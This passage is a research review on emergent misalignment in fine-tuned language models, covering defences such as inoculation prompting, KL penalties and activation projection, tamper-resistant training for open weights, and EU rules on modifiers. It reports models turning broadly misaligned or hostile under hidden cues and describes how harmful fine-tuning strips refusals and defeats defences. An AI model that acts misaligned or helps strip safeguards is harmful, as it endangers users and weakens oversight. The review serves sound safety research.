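Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, added 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples to datasets of insecure code and of bad legal, medical and security advice. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 18.8% to 2.2%.

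Choosing the examples carefully lowered it further, to 1.0%. For each candidate example, they compared the average loss $L_{\text{mis}}$ of models already misaligned by other datasets with the loss $L_{\text{al}}$ of the aligned model, and kept the examples with the highest

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon},$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with very low losses from dominating. They also dropped refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent.

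The first-order formula suggests why this selection works. If the misaligned models lie at an average displacement $\Delta$ from the aligned one, the numerator is about $\nabla L\cdot\Delta$, where $L$ is the loss on the candidate example. A training step on that example moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$, so examples with high scores push the weights away from the misaligned models. The developer doesn't need to know what the new dataset teaches. To protect against insecure code, the team used only models misaligned by bad advice, and misalignment still fell from 4.0% to 0.3%.

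But mixing may only confine the problem to certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for the 90% mixture and was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

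The first-order account would predict this. Chat examples keep outputs from changing much on chat-like prompts, while a prompt with code formatting probably has a gradient closer to that of the insecure code. The cue can also be a topic. In one case, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. Afterwards, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

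### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad training examples but adds a request for the bad behaviour to their prompts. The developer then uses the model without that request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour. In a simpler demonstration, they trained the model on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

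Inoculation can reduce both the error on the training example and the inner product of the gradients, which are the two factors in the first-order formula. If the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, the error is smaller. The instruction also makes the training prompts less similar to the prompts people use later, so the gradients may overlap less.

Making the prompts look different is not enough. Tan and colleagues found that an irrelevant string did not help, and neither did a near-copy of a working prompt that didn't mention the flaw in the code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training usually inoculated better against it. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. The fifth case is harder to explain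 by reduced error, because none of their instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on coding tests before training, yet training with them still reduced cheating. They think the model did not follow the instructions at first because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

Nadaf measured how an inoculating instruction changes the first training step. The instruction reduced the step's push towards misaligned answers about ten times as much as scrambled text of the same length did, and it changed the step's direction as well as its size. Nadaf did not continue the training to see whether the final model was better aligned.

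If weak overlap between gradients is part of the protection, prompts that resemble the inoculation should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that they do. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset whose answers match Hitler's biography, and the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the dataset's answer format. They inoculated against this with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler no more than 1% of the time, but with the inoculation prompt they almost always did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often revived the persona. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only prompts very close to it revived the persona.

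The same team revisited the teaching version of the insecure-code data, which works much like an inoculation. GPT-4.1 trained on it looked aligned on the usual questions. When the questions were presented as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from a model trained on secure code. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. So the original teaching control's apparent evidence that an innocent motive prevents misalignment depended partly on which prompts the researchers tried.

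Training a model on its own answers helps keep a fine-tune narrow. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt after training on another model's text, and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own text, it gave no misaligned answers under two similar prompts that did not ask for wrong answers.

### Penalising distance or changed outputs

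A developer can also add a penalty to the loss. Penalising distance in weight space did not help in the three-weight model, where the solution that spilled over also took the smaller weight change. Real fine-tuning may be similar. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned on only one subject.

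Drake and Eberstadt added such a penalty while training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. This training produced almost no misalignment even without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents it. However, the strongest penalty stopped the model from learning the behaviour it was being trained on, as the share of its code that was insecure fell from 9.9% to zero.

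A penalty on changed outputs targets spillover directly, since spillover consists of changed outputs. The usual form adds the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

For a small move $\Delta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. It therefore grows very little along directions that barely affect the answers and much faster along sensitive ones, whereas a distance penalty grows at the same rate along both.

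In the three-weight model, the effect of penalising outputs depends on which prompts the penalty covers. If we penalise the square of the output on $x_2$, then for any positive penalty, gradient descent reaches $(⅔, -⅓, ⅓)$, which fits $x_1$ perfectly and leaves the output on $x_2$ at 0. If we instead penalise changes to the output on $x_1$, with strength $\mu$, that output shrinks to $1/(1+\mu)$ and the output on $x_2$ is still half of it, which is no better than penalising distance.

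Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty on the training examples, so the toy model predicts a poor result. The penalty did better than that, reducing misaligned answers by about 92% on general questions and about 46% in the training subject. The difference may partly come from the scoring, because a uniform improvement can move many borderline answers past a fixed threshold. A language model also has many outputs on each example, and the penalty can keep the irrelevant ones from changing.

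The penalty did interfere with an unusual task in which arithmetic operators were redefined, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached about 34% accuracy on it, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed below 1%. The penalty did not impair learning to answer questions in Faroese, which was also new to the model. Computing the penalty on unrelated prompts would avoid a direct conflict with the new task, but the developer would again have to guess which prompts matter.

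### Restricting the directions of change

Other defences restrict learning only along chosen directions. Safe LoRA, by Hsu and colleagues (2024), projects each matrix of a finished adapter onto the corresponding part of an alignment vector. The entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found gives reason to doubt this approach. It suggests that projecting onto the leading alignment directions would keep about as much of a harmful update as of one that teaches mathematics.

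Changing the activations during training has given better results, though the effect depends on how they are changed. Let $u$ be a persona direction, and suppose the model fits its bad data best when its activations contain an amount $s$ of $u$. If the developer adds an amount $\alpha$ during training, the weights only have to supply $s-\alpha$, so the model has less of the persona once the developer stops adding it. If the developer subtracts $\alpha$, the weights have to supply $s+\alpha$, so the finished model has more of the persona. Projecting $u$ out erases whatever the weights write along it, so writing more does not improve the fit.

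Preventive steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training, does work for ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" vector at one layer, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 18.8% to 0.8%. But when the same method was used in reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model's score on school maths fell from 66% to 38% instead of rising to 91%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so a vector that disrupts those answers also disrupts its training data.

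Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction while training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random directions of the same length did not raise it. They too think that training compensates for the subtraction.

They conclude that removing the direction helps when the data are covertly harmful, like insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is explicit, as in the medical data. But they also used different methods, projecting the direction out for code and subtracting a fixed amount of it for medicine. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from explicitly bad advice, so the method probably matters more than whether the harm is covert.

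Projection has worked fairly well. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced it as concept ablation fine-tuning. Their method works like Nadaf's projection, except that it finds the directions by comparing the starting model with a misaligned fine-tune, which has to be trained first. Drake and Eberstadt report that it cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

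When Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction, 2.0% of the model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code (8.0%, compared with 10.4%). The reduction in misalignment was smaller than Nadaf's, but Nadaf's projection also blocked the narrow behaviour.

Softer restrictions have failed in two cases that Nadaf cites. When persona directions were penalised, training used other directions instead. A penalty on misalignment features delayed the behaviour only until a second pass over the data. The arithmetic above leaves out such workarounds because it treats $u$ as the only way to fit the data.

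Nadaf also prevented training from moving the weights themselves along the eight directions taken from finished harmful fine-tunes. This lowered the log-probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. The share of written answers that were misaligned hardly changed, falling from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at playing a convincing villain on request, scoring 3.50 on a test of this, compared with 9.31 without the restriction and 9.56 with the random one. That is a large loss for a small reduction in misalignment, particularly for anyone who uses the model to write fiction.

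### What the defences cost

Kaczér and colleagues compare several of these methods. The misalignment columns show averages over their four harmful datasets. Misalignment in the training subject should stay high, because that shows the model still learned from its data.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training subject | Accuracy with redefined operators | Maths after reinforcement learning |
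|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on changed activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | not tested |

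Mixing in selected examples looks like the best choice and adds little to the cost of training, but it left 13% of general answers incoherent, compared with 1% for the KL penalty and 18% with no defence. Its low misalignment rates may also be misleading, because models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data looked just as safe until the prompt contained a cue. Most of the figures come from single runs. Inoculation did better in the 32-billion-parameter model, and Drake and Eberstadt found that presenting insecure code as a requested security exercise lowered misalignment from 4.75% to zero in a model of that size.

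### Repairing a finished model

If a model is already misaligned, the repair that takes the least compute is to average its weights with those of its starting model, which gives $\theta_0+\tfrac12\Delta$. To first order, this halves every effect of the fine-tuning, good and bad. Curvature can improve the trade-off. If the task loss along the line between the two models is a parabola with its minimum at the fine-tuned model, the averaged model keeps three quarters of the improvement. If the damage to other answers is a parabola with its minimum at the starting model, as the Fisher estimate assumes, only a quarter of the damage remains. But if a hostile answer's log-probability rises in proportion to distance from the starting model, half of that rise remains.

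Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that explains why the average is usually a working model. If the loss never curves more sharply than $K$, its value at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two ends by at most

$$\frac{K}{8}\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

This is small for short fine-tunes, but it concerns only one loss, so a low value on the task does not show how fine-tuning affects the model's other behaviour.

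Another option is to add a safety vector, such as the difference between an aligned chat model and its base model. Yang and colleagues found harmful fine-tunes almost perpendicular to that vector, so the damaged model still contains nearly all of it. Adding more might strengthen refusals enough to compensate for the harmful change, but the geometry gives little reason to expect it to reverse that change. Subtracting the vector of a similar harmful fine-tune targets the change itself, but risks harming other abilities, as seen when researchers subtracted a toxicity vector from Llama 2.

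There is more direct evidence for retraining on good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misalignment almost disappeared on the usual questions. With the coding system prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that prompt but far below the 22.3% that remained when the model was trained on a mix of chat and 20% insecure code. Good data seem to work better after the bad data than mixed with them, at least when measured with this prompt.

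Editing the weights directly has gone badly. Nadaf tried three edits after training:

- Separating the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad character, and removing only the disposition. The ability fell more than the disposition did.
- Subtracting the persona component from the weight change of each of three misaligned models. This component made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
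- Projecting the persona directions out of the matrices that write into the activations passed between layers. Adding the persona back to the activations produced misaligned preferences at the same dose, 0.15, as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay in the subspace that the edit had cleared.

All three edits relied on persona directions found in the activations. Those directions overlap no more than chance would predict with the weight changes that make misaligned answers more common. Nadaf did not try a post-training edit to the eight weight directions used in the training restriction, so that might still work.

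### Telling removal from suppression

A defence has suppressed a behaviour if the model no longer shows it in normal use but can still easily produce it. Steering a model while it runs is the clearest example. When Syed subtracted a misalignment direction from the activations of four small models, they answered 21 to 51 fewer of the 115 non-coding prompts with code. The weights had not changed, so the behaviour would return as soon as the steering stopped.

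The most practical way to check a defence that changes the weights is to add cues to the test questions. The cues should include the format and subject of the bad data, and the wording of any inoculation prompt, along with its opposite and harmless variants. The starting model and a harmless fine-tune should answer the same prompts, since some cues might produce bad answers from any model. The samples also need to be large, since ruling out a bad-answer rate of 0.41% with 95% confidence takes about 730 clean answers.

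Nadaf's dose test instead checks for the mechanism. The idea is that if an edit has removed the disposition, producing misaligned answers should take a stronger push along the persona direction, and each increase in the push should have less effect. This standard seems too strict for a repair. The original chat model also gives misaligned answers when pushed hard enough, so a perfect repair that restored its exact weights would fail the test. Needing the same dose as before shows that the model can still adopt the persona, which it could do before it was fine-tuned. A fairer test would measure whether the repaired model is easier to push than the original chat model.

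Another way to test a repair is to fine-tune the repaired model and the starting model on the same small set of bad examples and record how quickly each becomes misaligned. If the repaired model becomes misaligned much sooner, the repair has not fully undone the earlier fine-tuning. The same test with harmless examples can reveal a defence that works only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues report that misalignment held down by a KL penalty came back after very little training without the penalty.

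## Protecting open models that anyone can fine-tune

The defences in the previous section work only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it with their own choice of training data and loss, so the developer can rely only on the protection it built in before release. Hosting sites, companies that use fine-tuned models, and regulators can still act afterwards.

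They have many models to keep up with. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in a report of August 2026, according to Constellation Research. About 180–210 new ones appeared a day over the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Both figures probably overstate the number of fine-tunes, because derivatives seem to include quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. But the Hugging Face count leaves out models that people fine-tune privately.

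### Making harmful fine-tuning slow

Tamper-resistant training tries to place the released model at a point in weight space from which harmful fine-tuning is slow, costly or ineffective. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, set out the options using standard results on how fast training converges. Let $\theta_0$ be the released model and $\theta_*$ a model that does the harmful task well. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the best method that uses only gradients is sure to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss after about

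$$\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|\,\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where $L$ is the largest curvature of the harmful task's loss. A defender could try to increase the distance or the curvature, or could look for a valley of high loss that training cannot leave.

Rosati and colleagues doubt that two of these options can work, which leaves curvature. Bad valleys are rare and hard to find, and training with added noise can escape them. Distance is hard to increase because a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks.

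A model with two weights shows why high curvature can slow training. Let the harmful loss be $\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac12Lv^2$, where only $u$ matters for the harmful behaviour. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable in $v$ if the learning rate exceeds $2/L$, so high curvature in $v$ forces small steps in $u$ too. At that limit, cutting the error in $u$ to 1% of its starting value takes about 230 steps when $L = 100$ and about 23,000 when $L = 10{,}000$.

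This curvature is different from the one that makes safety fragile. Springer and colleagues studied sharp directions in the loss on safe answers, where a small change to the weights does a lot of damage. A defender wants that loss to be flat along the path an attacker will take, and the attacker's own loss to be hard to reduce.

### From representation noising to outside tests

Two early methods date from 2024. Representation noising, also from a team led by Rosati, trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts resemble random noise, which should leave later fine-tuning less to build on. TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tune and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack achieves less.

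Neither TAR nor representation noising has held up well in outside tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and also damaged the model's fluency and general abilities. Rosati and colleagues later measured how many training steps it took to bring protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B to 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to bioweapons. At one common learning rate, the unprotected model took 20 steps, the one with representation noising took 30, and the one with TAR took 66. The defences slowed training, but by too little to hinder an attacker much.

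*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, covers 21 open models, five of them with extra defences, and nine kinds of tampering. The team tried many settings for each kind and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. They then scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Attacks pushed all 21 models above 0.74. The TAR defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, but some came from ignoring the required answer format.

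Developers of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that they withstand a few hundred at best, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. This is probably in part because a defence can slow training at the settings its developers tried but fail at others.

The defences look better against mild tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help people who damage a model by accident, even if it does nothing to stop a determined attacker.

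### The 2026 methods

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which is easy to describe in terms of task vectors. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, records the weight difference $\delta$, and then trains the original model to lower

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

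where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term asks the model to stay safe after someone adds the harmful task vector. The defender uses the same $\delta$ for many training steps, which saves computation, and then makes a new one. In effect, this widens the safety basin along the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with AdvBench requests after an attacker fine-tuned it. PATCHER's training included the first dataset's training data but not the other two datasets.

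| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER protects the model substantially against familiar data but hardly at all against the third dataset. This would make sense if the method flattens the landscape along the directions covered in its training and different harmful data can move the weights in other directions. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. But the model could still learn mathematics from later fine-tuning, so PATCHER doesn't protect it just by making it untrainable.

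SpecDef, the method of Rosati and colleagues, makes a model more or less untrainable. It greatly increases the curvature of the loss by enlarging the leading singular values of a few weight matrices, then adds matrices that cancel the change so the model's outputs stay the same. At high enough settings, every attempt to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on a biology task broke the model, even with optimisers designed to cope with curvature. But the method slows all fine-tuning, not just the harmful kind, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

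This kind of defence also fails against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo a broad class of such defences, including their own, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. These defences rearrange the weights without changing what the model computes, so an attacker can rearrange them again to make training fast. The researchers recommend looking for methods that do more than control the speed of convergence. PATCHER changes what the model computes, so the attack in the proof does not obviously apply to it, but its results on Toxic-DPO show a different weakness.

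### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the dangerous material out of pre-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, or 8–9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

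They then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material.

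The geometry suggests why. A model trained to hide its knowledge still has it in its weights, so a small change to the weights can expose it. This is probably also why harmful ability returned so quickly in the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues. If a model never learned the material, no nearby point in weight space contains that knowledge, so the attacker's data must supply it.

Rosati and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Their strongly filtered model reached about 62% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate they tried. But the unfiltered model had only just passed 50% on the same test when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it. The filtered model overtook it so quickly that it probably learned something about the test as well as about biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio,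 and they used versions of the test designed to remove such shortcuts. The two results may therefore measure different things, and running the faster attack on the stricter tests would be useful.

Even in the more favourable result, the protection is limited. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

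### Missing knowledge and changed character

Filtering out dangerous knowledge does not necessarily prevent a broad change in a model's behaviour. Ten examples are too few to teach a model virology, but they can change which of its possible answers it tends to give. A filtered model that became misaligned would lack some dangerous facts, but it could still write insecure code, deceive its users or encourage them to hurt themselves.

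O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful and toxic content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a propensity does not depend on precise knowledge. A filter is unlikely to remove every villain, liar and reckless adviser from a model's training data. Removing them might also backfire, because a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

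These studies measured dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests, and none tested whether tamper resistance prevents emergent misalignment. The closest test was pruning before fine-tuning, which reduced emergent misalignment when nobody was trying to restore it.

### Who can check a fine-tune

Before release, a developer can filter the training data, add whatever tamper resistance is available, and fine-tune its own model the way an attacker would. That last test is probably the most informative. If a short harmful fine-tune gives the model a dangerous ability, the developer should assume that the public version will have that ability too. It can still delay the release, which matters because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

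Hosting sites could check models as people upload them. Detectors are not accurate enough to justify removing models automatically, since most of the models they flag would be harmless, but reviewing the flagged models might be manageable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, new Qwen derivatives would produce about two false alarms a day, and the existing 151,448 would produce about 1,500 in total. A host will often have the starting model too, so it can compare the upload with it. The main weakness is that someone with bad intentions can use another site or train the model to pass the check.

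A host could also ask uploaders to name the starting model and describe the training data. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also describes a growing group of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other developers' models. A company using one of the resulting models may not know which model it started from or what data it was trained on.

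That company is still well placed to notice a problem. It knows its own system prompt, subject and answer format, and these cues can bring out misalignment that general tests miss. It can run the same prompts through the starting model, monitor inputs and outputs, and switch back if the fine-tune behaves badly. Fine-tuning software could also help by mixing in ordinary examples and running a safety test by default. These defaults would not affect an attacker, but most people who cause spillover by accident would presumably like to avoid it.

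### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover people who modify someone else's model. According to a passage quoted by PYMNTS, these people take on a provider's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The guidelines generally presume that a modification is significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, and that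 the original provider's own fine-tuning never counts as a new model under this threshold. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission put off enforcement until 2 August 2026.

Narrow fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The long attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens on models pretrained on 550 billion. That is about 0.055% of the original compute, or about 1/600 of the threshold. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples averaged 500 tokens each, training a model of the same kind on them once would take 3 million tokens, which is about 1/60,000 of the threshold.

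Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The insecure-code data and the secure-code control contain the same requests, and the two fine-tunes use similar amounts of data and compute, but only the insecure code produces broad misalignment. Dataset size alone is just as poor a guide, since Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 harmful examples to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93.

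Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the weights would work no better. The official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B is about 2,000 times as far from its starting model as the short AdvBench fine-tune that destroyed refusals. Springer and colleagues argue that the damage depends on how much of the change in weights lies along the few sharply curved directions, which can't be determined from the size of the change.

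The guidelines assign legal duties and were not designed to detect misalignment, so this objection is not quite fair to them. A threshold that caught every harmful fine-tune would also classify thousands of hobbyists as providers. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, calls the one-third figure only an "indicative rule of thumb". The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

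The underlying test could cover a small fine-tune with large effects, but it is unclear whether it covers a change of character. A model that only becomes hostile is no more general or capable than before, so a regulator would have to argue that its systemic risk had changed. A test based on behaviour would fit the evidence better. For example, companies that distribute a fine-tune widely could repeat the original developer's safety tests and publish any differences in the results. These tests would miss behaviour that appears only with particular cues, but they would at least measure the kind of change the law is meant to address.

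### The arguments over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it gives people control over technology they depend on. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, says that open release lets people audit and modify a model, keep data private, and own and control how the model is used. O'Brien and colleagues add that open weights help research and spread power more widely. The International AI Safety Report, which they quote at the start of their paper, says that most researchers could never afford to build such models and can find and fix flaws only if someone gives them access.

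The case for restriction starts from the fact that once a model is released, in the words of the same quotation, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of existing copies. Developers of leading closed models have warned that their systems may be close to dangerous thresholds, and Hossain and colleagues point out that the best open models are only several months behind. If fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, releasing a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone who can fine-tune it. Access to a closed model can be withdrawn. Rai notes that a ban briefly cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. This would have been impossible if the weights had been published.

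Research on weight geometry is most relevant to the claim that safeguards do not last. The evidence strongly supports this claim for refusals, because small changes to the weights remove them and no public defence has withstood varied attacks. The claim is weaker for safeguards that rely on missing knowledge, because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned.

The same research also supports part of the case for openness. Outside researchers could compute gradients, compare weight differences and test repairs largely because the weights of Qwen and Llama are public. They could study only the outputs of GPT-4o. Closed weights do not prevent spillover, since emergent misalignment first appeared in a model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI, unlike the publisher of an open model, can refuse a dataset or withdraw a fine-tuned model.

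Weight-space geometry is little help with the rest of the dispute. We cannot use it to determine how much a model helps a would-be attacker beyond what a search engine already offers, whether a few months' delay gives others time to prepare, or how dangerous it would be for a few companies to control the most capable systems.
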